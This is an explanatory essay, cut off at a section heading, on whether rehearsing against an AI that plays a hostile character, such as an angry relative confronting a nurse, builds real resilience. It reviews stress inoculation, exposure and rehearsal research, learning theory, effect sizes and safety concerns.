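# Can practice against a simulated hostile AI build real-world resilience safely?

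## What stress inoculation, exposure and rehearsal are, and what an AI opponent would change

Practice with a simulated adversary means rehearsing an encounter with a character who criticises, pressures, insults or threatens the user. Software plays the character, or a person plays it through software. Therapists and trainers have staged such scenes with human role-players for decades. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can play a character on instruction, so anyone with a phone can now rehearse alone. Such practice is meant to build resilience, which here means functioning well during and after real adversity, not just feeling confident when the practice ends.

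*A Large Language Model-Based Simulation Protocol Using ChatGPT* (Alefragkis, Aloizou and Chougia, 2026) describes an exercise that an intensive care nurse could do on her own laptop to practise dealing with angry relatives. She pastes in a prompt that has ChatGPT play a 50-year-old mother whose son arrived in the unit four hours ago after a car crash. Visiting hours are over and the mother refuses to leave the entrance. Her anger starts at 8 on a scale of 10. It drops by a point or two when the nurse acknowledges her feelings and explains the limits respectfully, and rises by as much when the nurse sounds dismissive or authoritarian. After six to eight replies, or whenever the nurse types "End simulation", the role-play stops and ChatGPT comments on skills such as empathy, listening and boundary-setting. Alefragkis and colleagues had not tried the exercise on any nurses when they published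 it, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence that it works.

The nurse's problem is common. In National Nurses United's *The State of Workplace Violence in Health Care in 2025-26* (2026), a survey of 1,267 US nurses by the country's largest nursing union, 70.3% reported a verbal threat in the past year and 63.1% reported anxiety, fear or heightened vigilance because of workplace violence. The union is campaigning for a federal law on workplace violence, and nurses with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. The share of abuse that comes from relatives varies by place. In *The Team Is Not Okay*, a study of US emergency department staff, 29.1% reported verbal abuse from visitors and 71.1% reported it from patients. *Prevalence and determinants of workplace violence among nurses in public tertiary hospitals* found that relatives accounted for 56% of the verbal abuse in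 Enugu state, Nigeria. The effects can last. *Understanding Violence Toward Canadian Nurses From Patients' Family and Visitors* (Ritchie, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from 168 nurses who named such violence as the worst event of their working lives. After a man told one nurse he would be waiting in the parking lot, the nurse was terrified for several weeks of arriving at the hospital or leaving it.

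### The three methods

Stress inoculation training teaches coping skills first and adds stress afterwards. The psychologists Donald Meichenbaum and Roy Cameron devised it in the early 1970s for people with phobias. Their clients learned to see fear as a mixture of bodily arousal and discouraging self-talk, practised relaxing and talking themselves through it, and then used both skills while the experimenters gave them electric shocks at unpredictable moments. The training no longer uses shocks, but it keeps the same order. Meichenbaum's *Stress Inoculation Training* (2018) describes eight to fourteen sessions, which a therapist tailors to the patient. The patient first learns about stress, then learns and rehearses coping skills, and finally applies them to graded stressors, in imagination and role-play and then in life. *Stress Inoculation Training for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2021),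 a brief from the US military's Psychological Health Center of Excellence, classes the method as anxiety management that does not focus on past trauma.

The nurse would start by working out with a therapist how she reacts when a relative shouts: her pulse races, she thinks she must have done something wrong, and her tone becomes clipped. She would learn to slow her breathing, and would prepare a few sentences to say to herself and a few to say aloud. Someone would raise their voice at her only after this preparation, and mildly at first.

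Exposure aims to reduce fear itself. Psychiatric Times applies the term to any treatment in which people systematically confront what they fear, whether an object, a situation, a thought or a bodily sensation. The idea goes back to Mary Cover Jones, who in 1924 described bringing a rabbit gradually closer to a frightened boy called Peter while he ate, until he could hold it in his lap. Between 1948 and 1956, the South African psychiatrist Joseph Wolpe turned the idea into a procedure in which patients relaxed and worked their way up a ranked list of fears. Most exposure therapists still begin with milder fears and work up gradually, while flooding begins with some of the strongest.

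For the nurse, exposure would mean writing down what she expects to happen when a relative shouts (that she will freeze, or cry, or that he will hit her). She would then stay in such situations repeatedly, from curt questions to screamed threats, until she learned that what she fears does not happen or that she can bear it. Her choice of words would hardly matter. The method fits her case a little less well because some of her fear may be accurate. A third of the nurses in the union's survey reported a slap, punch or kick in the past year. Only 4 of 759 staff in *The Team Is Not Okay* reported a physical assault by a visitor, but in Enugu relatives were responsible for 78% of the physical violence. A therapist would want to know which ward she works on before telling her that shouting rarely leads to violence.

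Behavioural rehearsal trains skill by having people act out a difficult encounter in advance, usually with a model to copy and feedback afterwards. It became a standard part of assertiveness training. *Assertiveness Training* (Speed, Goldstein and Goldfried, 2018) traces the history of that training to a 1949 book by Andrew Salter, who urged inhibited patients to say what they thought and felt in sentences beginning with "I". Wolpe took this up in the 1950s because he saw speaking up, like relaxation, as a way to reduce anxiety. He distinguished it from aggression, which puts the other person down. Arnold Lazarus, who worked with Wolpe, later described unassertive people as lacking social skills that they could learn. In rehearsal, the nurse would watch a colleague tell the mother that she cannot come in yet, try it herself, hear that she quoted the rules before acknowledging the mother's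 fear, and try again.

In practice the methods overlap. Meichenbaum's application phase includes both rehearsal and exposure, and Speed and colleagues note that rehearsing a feared conversation may work as exposure. Meichenbaum recounts that when Edna Foa's group compared stress inoculation with prolonged exposure in women who had survived sexual assault, they left out the application phase to keep the two treatments distinct. Some of the evidence on stress inoculation therefore comes from a version without its graded practice under stress.

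The same conversation with a simulated mother could serve any of these methods, depending on what comes before it and what counts as success. As written, the exercise by Alefragkis and colleagues is rehearsal. It gives feedback on the nurse's wording but doesn't teach her to calm herself, and it starts at an intensity of 8, near where a graded programme would finish. Whether she needs rehearsal depends on why she struggles. Speed and colleagues distinguish people who lack the skill from people who have it but are too anxious to use it. They describe a woman in finance who was assertive enough to earn a senior post but could not press male superiors for the staff they had promised her. A nurse who knows what to say but goes blank when someone shouts may get little from advice on phrasing.

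### What changes when the opponent is an AI

Medical schools already hire actors, called standardised patients, to play difficult people. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, call them the gold standard for teaching conversations about serious illness, but say that cost, availability and consistency limit their use. Duke's *AI-Powered VR Nursing Training*, a virtual-reality simulation in which a language model drives an aggressive patient, started from the same concern that learners need dozens of repetitions, which are too expensive with actors. An AI can play a shouting relative at any hour, as often as a learner needs, at almost no cost.

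An AI opponent is also adjustable. In the Duke simulation, the patient's voice, body language and emotional intensity shift as the nurse talks. In the ChatGPT exercise, a user can request a milder mother by changing one number in the prompt, though the model may not then play her more mildly. Practice with an AI is private in that no colleague sees the nurse struggle, but her words reach whoever runs the model. Alefragkis and colleagues therefore tell learners to leave out names, dates and clinical details, and Duke can host its model on its own server.

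Practice against an AI usually takes place without a clinician. In one of Meichenbaum's cases, a therapist treated a 30-year-old veteran with suicidal thoughts who had abandoned two earlier programmes. The therapist saw to her safety first, including her access to weapons, let her decide how much to disclose and how fast, and asked for her feedback at every session. When the nurse practises alone at her laptop, nobody asks whether a relative assaulted her last month or notices that her hands are shaking. Alefragkis and colleagues write that oversight by an educator remains important, but a learner can complete their exercise without it. The people most drawn to such practice may be those who most need supervision. In the union's survey, 23.2% said they had difficulty working in surroundings that reminded them of a past incident.

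The importance of expertise is less clear than this suggests. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, pooled 37 studies and found, to their surprise, that trainers without doctorates got better results than trainers with them. But even the trainers without doctorates were people who could see the trainee and stop the training.

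If an AI opponent made unlimited practice almost free, hospitals would have one more reason to train nurses instead of providing security staff. Ritchie and colleagues warn that attributing relatives' violence to poor communication puts the responsibility on the individual nurse and hides the role of understaffing and weak management. Training is already the most common preventive measure in National Nurses United's survey. In that survey, 74.8% of nurses said their employer provides training, while 35.5% said staff are available at all times to respond to violence.

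### How to tell whether practice worked

A claim that practice "works" can mean quite different things. They form a ladder, from what is easiest to measure to what matters most:

1. Distress in the session: how anxious the nurse feels, or how fast her heart beats, while the simulated mother shouts.
2. Confidence afterwards: how well she thinks she would handle the next angry relative.
3. Rated skill: the score that an instructor or a program gives her replies to a simulated relative.
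4. Behaviour in a real encounter: what she does when an actual father is shouting at the actual door.
5. Mental health months later: whether she sleeps, comes to work without dread and stays in the job.

Only the last two show resilience, because only they involve real adversity. The others concern the practice itself, and a gain there leads to resilience only if it transfers, meaning that it carries over to a different person, situation or time. Distress is the hardest to interpret. If the nurse feels less of it in her fifth session, she may have become steadier, or she may just have got used to ChatGPT. Confidence can do harm if it exceeds her skill and keeps her in a corridor she ought to leave.

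Gains also tend to shrink higher up the ladder. Saunders and colleagues found that stress inoculation had its largest effect on anxiety about the particular task, a smaller one on general anxiety in the moment and the smallest on performance. They note that this supports the folk wisdom that people can more easily learn to feel better about a task than to do it better. Even so, researchers often measure only the lower rungs. Alefragkis and colleagues' proposed pilot study of their exercise would measure satisfaction, confidence, the quality of written replies and an educator's ratings, none of which reaches the fourth rung. Real encounters are harder to study, partly because the outcome depends so much on the other person. A relative may keep shouting at a nurse who does everything right, so it is fairer to measure how she functions than whether he calms down.

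Even the right outcome means little without a comparison group. Meichenbaum estimates that about 75% of people recover after trauma, most of them presumably without any training. So if three-quarters of the nurses who practised with an AI are well six months after a frightening incident, the practice may have had no effect. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the practice or to a control group, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and a later difference probably comes from the practice.

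Much then depends on what the control group does. Some controls merely wait. Others spend the same amount of time on some neutral activity, which is a stiffer test, because attention and the expectation of improvement help people too. Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, d (or its close relative g):

d = (average of the practice group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

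The standard deviation measures how widely individuals' scores spread. By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.5, the average person who practised does better than about 69% of the control group. The choice of control group can nearly halve the measured effect. For anxiety about a particular task, Saunders and colleagues found correlations that convert to a d of about 1.5 against groups that had no contact with the trainers, and about 0.8 against groups that received equivalent attention. The type of control group made no significant difference for performance.

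### What "safe" means

Practice with a simulated adversary is safe if it causes few serious harms and few lasting setbacks, and if it leaves no group worse off, even when the average result is good. Distress during a session does not make the practice unsafe, since exposure and inoculation both provoke some on purpose. A bad night's sleep after the simulated mother's tirade is a temporary harm. It would be a lasting setback if the nurse started swapping shifts to avoid the unit's entrance and was still doing so a month later.

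Serious harms are rare enough that small studies can miss them. Trials record serious adverse events, meaning medical events such as a hospital admission or a threat to life, whether or not the treatment caused them. If a trial of 60 people records none, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of participants. If a trial of 30 records none, the rate could be as high as about 10%.

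Averages can also hide harm. Suppose that 100 nurses practise, that 80 of them improve by half a standard deviation and that the other 20, who have all been assaulted by a relative, get worse by the same amount. The average gain is 0.3 standard deviations, which a trial would report as a modest success. Readers would learn that the 20 got worse only if the researchers had asked about past assaults before the first session and analysed those nurses separately.

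## Theories of why practised hostility might help or fail

Exposure therapy borrows much of its theory from experiments on fear conditioning. In these experiments, a tone sounds just before a shock, and the animal soon fears the tone alone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the fear fades, which psychologists call extinction. They agree that something similar happens in exposure therapy but disagree about what a person learns as the fear fades. The answer affects how long a simulated opponent should shout, how harsh it should get and whether the user should have a button to stop it.

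### Habituation and inhibitory learning

Habituation is the weakening of a response when the same thing happens repeatedly. In 1986 Edna Foa and Michael Kozak made it central to emotional processing theory, which guided exposure therapists for years. They argued that a patient's fear has to rise at the start of a session, fall before the end and peak lower the next time. Under this theory, the nurse would keep talking to the shouting mother until she herself felt calmer, and her therapist would take that calm as a sign of learning.

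A review by Craske, Kircanski and colleagues (2008), *Optimizing inhibitory learning during exposure therapy*, found that the fall in patients' fear during a session did not predict how they fared later. The fall between sessions was a somewhat better predictor. In one experiment, people who continued until their fear was gone had regained more of it four weeks later than people who stopped when it had halved. In another, people with a fear of heights visited balconies in a jumbled order (eighth floor, second, tenth, third), while a comparison group repeated each floor before moving to the next. The jumbled group had higher peaks of anxiety during practice but less general anxiety a month later. Foa's group has since revised its theory in response to such findings, according to *Does prediction error during exposure relate to clinical outcomes*, the protocol for a study of social anxiety.

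Craske and colleagues explain exposure by inhibitory learning instead. The patient keeps the old association between shouting and catastrophe but forms a competing one, between shouting and no catastrophe. The new association forms when events contradict what the patient expected, and a larger contradiction should produce more learning. *Maximizing exposure therapy* (Craske, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) therefore bases the length of the exercise on the patient's prediction. One father with obsessive thoughts was 80% certain that he would try to suffocate his baby son if he rested a hand on the sleeping boy's neck for ten minutes. Shorter periods worried him less, so he did it for ten minutes. Likewise, if the nurse expects to burst into tears after five minutes of shouting, a two-minute exercise does not test that prediction.

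The expectancy violation theory is hard to reconcile with stress inoculation. Meichenbaum's patients learn calming self-talk before anyone provokes them, whereas Craske and colleagues avoid reassurance beforehand because it reduces the surprise, and leave discussion until afterwards. The evidence doesn't settle which approach is right. Habituation has failed as a measure of learning, but that doesn't prove that surprise causes the learning. Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023) wrote in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* that causal evidence for the theory's assumptions "remains elusive".

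### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the role of surprise into an equation in 1972. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call theirs the most influential theory of associative learning. It gives the change in what an animal or person has learned about a cue on a single occasion:

change in V = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly the cue, such as a raised voice, predicts harm. The learning rates α and β lie between 0 and 1. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the harmful event. λ depends on the size of the harm and is zero when no harm occurs. ΣV is the sum of the predictions from every cue present, and using this sum set the rule apart from earlier ones.

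Suppose a raised voice has a V of 0.8 for the nurse, αβ is 0.3, and the harm she expects does not come. V changes by 0.3 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.24, so her fear falls from 0.8 to 0.56.

A safety signal is a cue that predicts the absence of harm. It acquires a negative V by being present when other cues predict harm and none follows. An exit button might work this way, and so might the thought "it is only a machine". If a safety signal worth −0.5 is added to the example, ΣV is only 0.3, and the change is 0.3 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.09. The nurse learned less from the absence of harm because she expected less harm.

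Repetition widens the difference, because the rule updates every cue present and so credits each calm ending partly to the safety signal. The following numbers assume that learning is equally fast for both cues.

| Sessions completed | Fear, having practised without the signal | Fear during practice with the signal | Fear when the signal is later absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
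| 1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

After five sessions with the button, the nurse feels almost no fear at her laptop. Without the button, her fear would still be 0.65, and further practice would barely lower it. The exercise would look successful if judged by her distress during it.

The numbers are invented, and a weaker signal does less damage. With a signal worth −0.1, the first fall is 0.21. The rule also has known faults. It wrongly predicts that a safety signal will lose its power if it appears alone and no harm follows, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Summary*, from a textbook on learning. It also treats extinction as unlearning, a lowering of V, so it cannot by itself explain why fear comes back.

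### When the feared event does happen

Exposure suits fears of things that are mostly harmless. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016), in *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, compare an anxiety disorder to an alarm that keeps going off without a real threat. When the therapist brings in the dog and it does not bite, λ is zero. A hostile opponent is different because the nurse fears being shouted at, and the simulated mother does shout at her. If the tirade is as bad as she expected, λ is 0.8 and she learns nothing. If it is worse, with a λ of 1, her fear rises by 0.06. On the inhibitory account, as summarised in *Does prediction error during exposure relate to clinical outcomes*, exposure helps only to the extent that the patient's fears do not come true.

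Practice with a hostile character therefore has to test a different belief, "I cannot cope", which the simulation can contradict. It can't support "Nobody will attack me", because its purpose is to attack, and that belief is false in many hospitals anyway. Blakey and Abramowitz note that for some patients the main complaint is a belief about coping, such as being unable to bear prolonged panic, and Craske and colleagues count it as learning when a bad outcome turns out to be manageable. The prediction has to be specific. For socially anxious patients, Craske and colleagues do not accept "I will get anxious", which will probably come true and so tests nothing. The nurse might predict that if the mother calls her heartless, she will be unable to finish her sentence.

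The closest precedent in exposure therapy is a technique that deliberately includes the feared event now and then. Craske and colleagues arrange occasional rejections for socially anxious patients and encourage them to seek out more. In a conditioning experiment with human volunteers, occasional shocks during extinction kept fear high at the time but weakened its later return. Craske and colleagues call for further evidence, and they rule the technique out on ethical grounds where the danger could traumatise someone again. The technique relies on most encounters ending well, so an opponent who insults the user in every session departs from it.

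A language model also has no body, so it cannot show the nurse whether a real father will hit her. Blakey and Abramowitz distinguish safety behaviours, which guard against imaginary threats, from sensible precautions such as washing one's hands after touching raw meat. Stepping back from a man with a raised fist is a sensible precaution, and training that taught her to see it as a symptom would make her less safe, even if she felt calmer.

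### Why fear returns in new settings

If the old memory survives extinction, the fear can return, and Craske and colleagues list four ways this happens. Fear can come back as time passes (spontaneous recovery), in a new setting (renewal), after some other bad event (reinstatement), or when the original harm happens again, in which case people relearn the fear faster than they first learned it. A nurse who had practised successfully might become afraid again after a long leave, on a different ward, after a car accident or after another assault.

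Renewal, the return of fear in a different setting, is the most awkward of the four for practice at a laptop. The psychologist Mark Bouton proposed that a cue has two meanings after extinction and that the setting determines which one applies. Someone who has learned to treat shouting as an exercise at the kitchen table may still take it as a sign of danger at the entrance to the unit. In animals, renewal is strongest when the test takes place where the fear began. Craske and colleagues report that people with a fear of spiders were more afraid when they met a spider somewhere other than the place of treatment. Most such differences were statistically significant but too small to matter clinically, though they grew when the settings differed more. Mentally rehearsing the treatment setting before the new encounter reduced the return of fear. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and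 Bodily Symptoms* (2026) records that researchers have renamed the account inhibitory retrieval theory because retrieval has become so prominent in it.

*Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem more exactly. In its model, people group experiences by the hidden cause they infer, and store separate expectations for each cause. For example, someone who has been bullied and humiliated may meet a friendly stranger during therapy and conclude that people around the clinic are friendly, but still believe that people in general are dangerous. Their fear drops quickly because the "safe" group of memories never contained any harm, and it returns as soon as they infer the dangerous cause again.

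An AI opponent makes this kind of sorting very easy. The nurse knows she is typing to a program, so she already has a separate category for what she learns. The lesson that "angry chatbots can't hurt me" may not change what she expects from angry fathers. The model also leads to a disagreement about how intense the practice should be. Craske and colleagues want the largest possible surprise. Berwian and colleagues predict that a very large surprise encourages people to form a new category, while a moderate one is more likely to change the old belief. They present their suggestions as hypotheses to test before anyone changes treatment. Both groups would vary the practice for people who readily form new categories, so that the safe memories cover more situations. For the nurse, that could mean different relatives, different complaints and some sessions on the ward.

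### Controllable and uncontrollable stress

A separate line of research concerns how much control people and animals have over a stressor while it lasts. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs in pairs. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel. Its partner received the same shocks, of the same length, but could not stop them. The experimenters then put the dogs in a box where they could escape shock by jumping a low barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned to jump as well as dogs that had received none, while their partners failed to learn. Dogs given escapable shocks first did not become helpless after later inescapable ones, an effect Seligman and Maier called immunization.

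Seligman and Maier first concluded that helpless dogs had learned that their actions were useless. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) now argue the reverse, that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself and animals learn that they have control. The main evidence comes from rats that could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. When Amat and colleagues silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the rats turned the wheel as quickly as ever but later behaved as if they had never had control. When the group activated the same region in rats whose wheels did nothing, those rats later escaped normally.

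The protection gained from controlling a stressor can extend to a kind of hostility. Rats that had been able to escape shocks a week earlier did not show the usual effects of defeat by another rat, even though different experimenters ran the two procedures on different floors. Rats that had control in adolescence were still protected against inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults. But almost all of this work used males. Control did not protect females, apparently because turning the wheel to stop the shock became a habit, though they did gain protection when researchers blocked certain dopamine receptors. Even in males, stress hormones rose just as much with control as without it.

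Human experiments have used milder stressors. Catherine Hartley and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to escapable shocks, matched inescapable shocks or no shocks, and a week later taught all of them to fear a new cue. Volunteers who had been able to escape the shocks lost the new fear more readily, and it did not return the next day, while those who had not been able to escape lost it more slowly. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* reports consistent results from brain imaging.

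*Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (Meier, Meine and colleagues, 2025) found a narrower benefit in 168 healthy young adults, most of whom received shocks to the hand with bursts of noise. Participants who could stop the shocks and noise by pressing the right key felt less helpless than those who could not, but their depression and anxiety scores were no better. Women with control also had a smaller rise in negative mood than women without it, the opposite of the pattern in rats, although this result changed when the researchers kept outliers in. The control was rather weak, since participants with control pressed the right key only 53% of the time and rated their control at 3.4 out of 7.

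Feeling in control mattered separately from having control. Participants who felt little control throughout were more helpless, and their depression scores rose more, even after Meier and colleagues accounted for their group. But this comparison was not randomised. Participants who felt little control had also received slightly more stimulation, and feeling miserable may make people think they have less control.

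In the ChatGPT exercise, the nurse can control the encounter by typing "End simulation" or by calming the mother with good replies. The second kind of control is closer to what she needs at work, but it could mislead her. Good replies calm real relatives less reliably than they calm the simulated mother, so when a relative stays angry despite a good reply, the nurse may conclude that she has failed.

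### Small doses, confidence and past adversity

A study of young squirrel monkeys gives some direct support to the idea that small stresses prepare an individual for large ones. Karen Parker, David Lyons and colleagues (2004) took 11 monkeys away from their families for an hour a week over ten weeks and left nine others undisturbed. Two months later they put each monkey in an unfamiliar cage with its mother. The monkeys that had been separated clung to their mothers less, explored more and had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

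The separations were brief and a week apart, and each ended with a return to the family, so the result is weak evidence about an adult who argues with a chatbot for two hours every night. The study was also small, and separation in infancy is very different from being insulted. The undisturbed monkeys may have had unusually uneventful lives, in which case the experiment shows the harm of too little challenge. The finding also fits poorly with the work on control, since the young monkeys could not end their separations. Perhaps short, predictable stress followed by recovery helps for a reason other than control.

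Mark Seery and colleagues (2010) reported a similar pattern in people. They followed 2,398 US adults and found that those who had been through some serious adversities had less distress and higher life satisfaction than those who had been through none or many. This group also seemed less affected by recent misfortunes. But the study was observational, so it can't show that some adversity caused these benefits. People who reported none may have forgotten some or may differ in other ways, and those with a few may have had money and friends to help them recover. Even if some adversity does help, these results don't support adding stress to the life of someone who has already had a lot.

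In Albert Bandura's theory, practice helps by raising self-efficacy, a person's conviction that they can do what a situation requires. Bandura held that successful performance is the best way to raise it. On this account, the nurse should practise at a level where she can succeed, and how frightened she feels is secondary. Craske and colleagues (2008) found that self-efficacy is associated with better results in exposure therapy, but mostly in studies that measured confidence and behaviour at the same time. The one study that tracked changes in confidence during treatment did not find that they predicted later performance.

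Learners may also overestimate how much they have learned. Craske and colleagues cite research in which massed practice, constant conditions and continuous feedback produced fast improvement and an illusion of competence, but little lasting learning. A user who replays the same simulated mother ten times in an evening, and watches her soften each time, meets all three conditions. Praise alone may do even less. Meier and colleagues falsely told some participants that they coped better than 91% of people, and had them recall three difficulties they had overcome. Their confidence in coping rose no more than that of the other participants.

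### Conflicting predictions about the exit button

The research on control suggests giving the user a way to stop the hostility, since a stressor she can end should do less harm and may prepare her for one she can't. But inhibitory learning theory suggests that this option is a safety signal. If she gets through the tirade, she may conclude that she managed only because she could have left, and still believe that she cannot cope. Experiments with patients have not resolved this. Blakey and Abramowitz cite a meta-analysis that found no strong evidence for either removing or adding safety behaviours during exposure.

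The predictions may be compatible because they concern different times. In Hartley's experiment, volunteers controlled one stressor a week before they learned and then lost a fear of something else. A safety signal interferes while a fear is fading. An exit could therefore help in early sessions and hinder later ones. Craske and colleagues (2014) prefer to remove safety signals at once, and would phase them out gradually only to keep patients from dropping out.

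Someone practising alone can't safely give up the exit button, because nobody else is there to stop the session. She could, however, predict beforehand when she will have to press it. If she expects to last two minutes and stays for six, she has evidence against her belief, though weaker evidence than if she had had no way out. How much this weakness matters depends on where she will need the skill. A call-centre worker whose employer lets staff hang up on abusive callers has an exit button at work too, so the safety signal is also present in real encounters. The nurse at the entrance to intensive care often cannot walk away, so the last column of the table matters most for her.

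## Trials of inoculation, exposure and rehearsal led by people

Researchers have tested stress inoculation, exposure and rehearsal in well over a hundred trials, nearly all led by a human trainer or therapist. Most trials measured how anxious people felt or how well they performed a task soon after training. Very few measured how people coped with someone hostile, and the best of those concerned sexual assault, which is quite different from being shouted at by a relative.

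### Stress inoculation

The 37 studies that Saunders and colleagues pooled were published between 1977 and 1991 and included 1,837 people. Participants' fears included exams, speeches, mathematics, dental treatment and abseiling. The table gives the results as effect sizes (d), converted from correlations. Its last two columns compare studies in which people imagined the stressful situation with studies in which they acted it out. Some studies fit neither description.

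| Outcome | Comparisons | All studies | Imagined practice | Acted-out practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about the task | 19 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 0.56 |
| General anxiety in the moment | 40 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Performance | 11 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 1.08 |

Practice with an AI opponent most resembles the last column, because the nurse has to find her own words while the mother shouts. Acting out had a larger effect than imagining on performance, but a smaller one on anxiety about the task. The figure of 1.08 comes from only three comparisons, on learned helplessness, computer use and exams.

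Studies with more sessions reported larger falls in anxiety. Saunders and colleagues estimated that one session would lower anxiety about the task by about 0.6 standard deviations, and that six or seven sessions would produce the average effect. For general anxiety, they estimated a fall of about 0.5 standard deviations after one session and the average effect after four or five. Extra sessions made no difference to performance. Saunders and colleagues suggest that most programmes taught people to calm down, which may be necessary for performing well under stress but isn't enough. These findings come from comparing different studies, so the longer programmes may also have been better in other ways.

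Smaller groups did better on general anxiety and on performance. The performance benefit fell so steeply with group size that the fitted line reaches zero at 15 trainees. Anxiety about the task fell more in larger groups, perhaps because a group provides an audience for people who fear speaking in public. The advantage of small groups doesn't necessarily extend to practising alone with an AI, because trainees in small groups got more of the trainer's attention, and a nurse alone at her laptop gets none.

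Trainers without doctorates did surprisingly well because they were typically master's students whom faculty members supervised directly. The comparison was therefore between somewhat different levels of training.

The pooled studies also leave out much of what matters for practice against a hostile opponent. Saunders and colleagues excluded studies of anger, and none of the studies they list seems to have measured how people coped with a hostile person. One study trained beginning nursing students, in two sessions with groups of 19, and found no effect on their anxiety. Very few studies made practice gradually more stressful, so Saunders and colleagues could not test whether this helps, although an adjustable opponent is one of the main attractions of AI. They also did not analyse how long the gains lasted.

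### Practice under pressure

Pressure training exposes people to stress, as inoculation does, but usually doesn't teach them how to cope with it. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, by Low, Sandercock and colleagues, pooled 14 studies, ten in sport and four in police or SWAT shooting, with 394 participants in total. The trainees practised a physical skill, such as putting or throwing darts, while the experimenters added prizes, penalties or an audience that judged them. The control groups practised just as much without the added pressure, so comparing the groups isolates the effect of pressure better than a comparison with a waiting list would.

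The pooled effect was 0.85. It fell to 0.67, with a plausible range of 0.41 to 0.94, when one study was excluded. In that study, SWAT trainees risked hitting a live "hostage" with a soap bullet if they missed the target. For scale, in one golf experiment the pressure-trained group holed about 2.5 more putts out of 25 than the control group.

Pressure training seemed to improve performance without making people calmer. In experiments by Oudejans and Pijpers, both the trained players and the control group remained anxious in the final test, but the trained players performed better. This supports the view that falling distress is a poor measure of learning. Exposure alone was not enough, since dart players who experienced the pressure without throwing at the same time got worse when tested under it. By analogy, a nurse who only listens to recorded abuse may gain less than one who has to answer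 it.

Low and colleagues found no clear benefit from more sessions. The effect was 0.73 in six studies with one session, 0.72 in four studies with two to five, and 0.42 in three studies with more than five. The last figure has a plausible range of −0.65 to 1.50, which includes both a large benefit and considerable harm. The comparison also can't separate the number of sessions from participants' experience, because every study of novices used a single session. Low and colleagues suggest that the pressure might wear off during long programmes, but also that the benefit of these programmes might appear only in tests weeks or months later.

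Only one of the 14 studies included such a delayed test. The tests also used the same kind of artificial pressure as the practice, and Low and colleagues call for measurements in competitions and real incidents. The one study that looked at competition, with young cricketers, found that the trained group did better overall but did not examine high-pressure moments separately. The intensity of practice may matter less than expected. Dart players who practised with mild anxiety performed better under greater anxiety in the laboratory, which suggests that a mildly rude AI could prepare someone for a very rude person.

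Some of the police officers faced an opponent who fired back, but the researchers measured their shooting. Aiming well under fire is a different skill from replying sensibly to an insult, and Low and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether pressure training carries over even from one tennis stroke to another.

### Exposure for social anxiety and post-traumatic stress

Reviewers often pool exposure with other parts of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which also works directly on patients' beliefs, so their figures are for the combined treatment. For social anxiety, the Japanese *Clinical practice guideline for social anxiety disorder (2021)* relies on a British analysis that compared many treatments at once. Exposure and social-skills training, which the analysis grouped together, improved symptoms, as did self-help. Individual CBT did best and was the only treatment that beat both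 waiting lists and placebos.

A therapy's measured effect can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *Short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy for social anxiety disorder* (2026) pooled trials of a therapy that explores patients' inner conflicts and relationships and does not centre on planned exposure to what they fear. Its effect was 0.97 against waiting lists, in six comparisons, and 0.01 against other active treatments, in nine. So if socially anxious people who practise with a hostile chatbot improve much more than people on a waiting list, the hostility may not have contributed to the improvement.

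The same problem is worse for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Implementing Prolonged Exposure Therapy in a Community Substance Use Treatment Program* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which 65% to 86% of patients responded to prolonged exposure, a treatment in which patients retell the traumatic memory and approach situations they have avoided. But those rates include patients who would have improved anyway. *Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders* (2022) compared CBT with placebo treatments, including a therapy that addresses present problems rather than the trauma. In seven PTSD trials, CBT's advantage was an effect size of only 0.14, which means that the average CBT patient does better than about 56% of placebo patients. Contact with a supportive therapist may therefore account for much of the improvement. The small advantage doesn't mean that CBT is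 nearly useless for PTSD, because some of the placebos probably helped patients too.

In the PTSD trials, more patients also dropped out of CBT (21%) than out of placebo treatment (15%). Dropout can be far higher when the disorder is chronic or severe. *MDMA-assisted therapy and current treatment options*, a review of treatments for such cases, lists dropout rates from prolonged exposure of 27% to 64% in most trials and 13% in one. People drop out for many reasons, including recovery and inconvenient appointments, but some presumably leave because the treatment distresses them. Too few social anxiety studies reported dropout for the British analysis to assess it.

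These patients had a therapist who expected them the following week. An app user who is upset by a simulated bully can delete the app, and the developer may never learn why. A trial that reports results only for users who finished will leave out many of the people the practice upset most.

None of these pooled results measures how patients dealt with hostile people. The PTSD trials measured symptoms after past events. The social anxiety trials come closer, because the patients fear that others will judge or reject them. But their symptoms can fall because they discover that most people are kind, which would not help the nurse with an angry relative. There is even less evidence on virtual-reality exposure. *The gold-standard treatment for social anxiety disorder* found six suitable trials, with 358 participants.

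### Rehearsing resistance to a real aggressor

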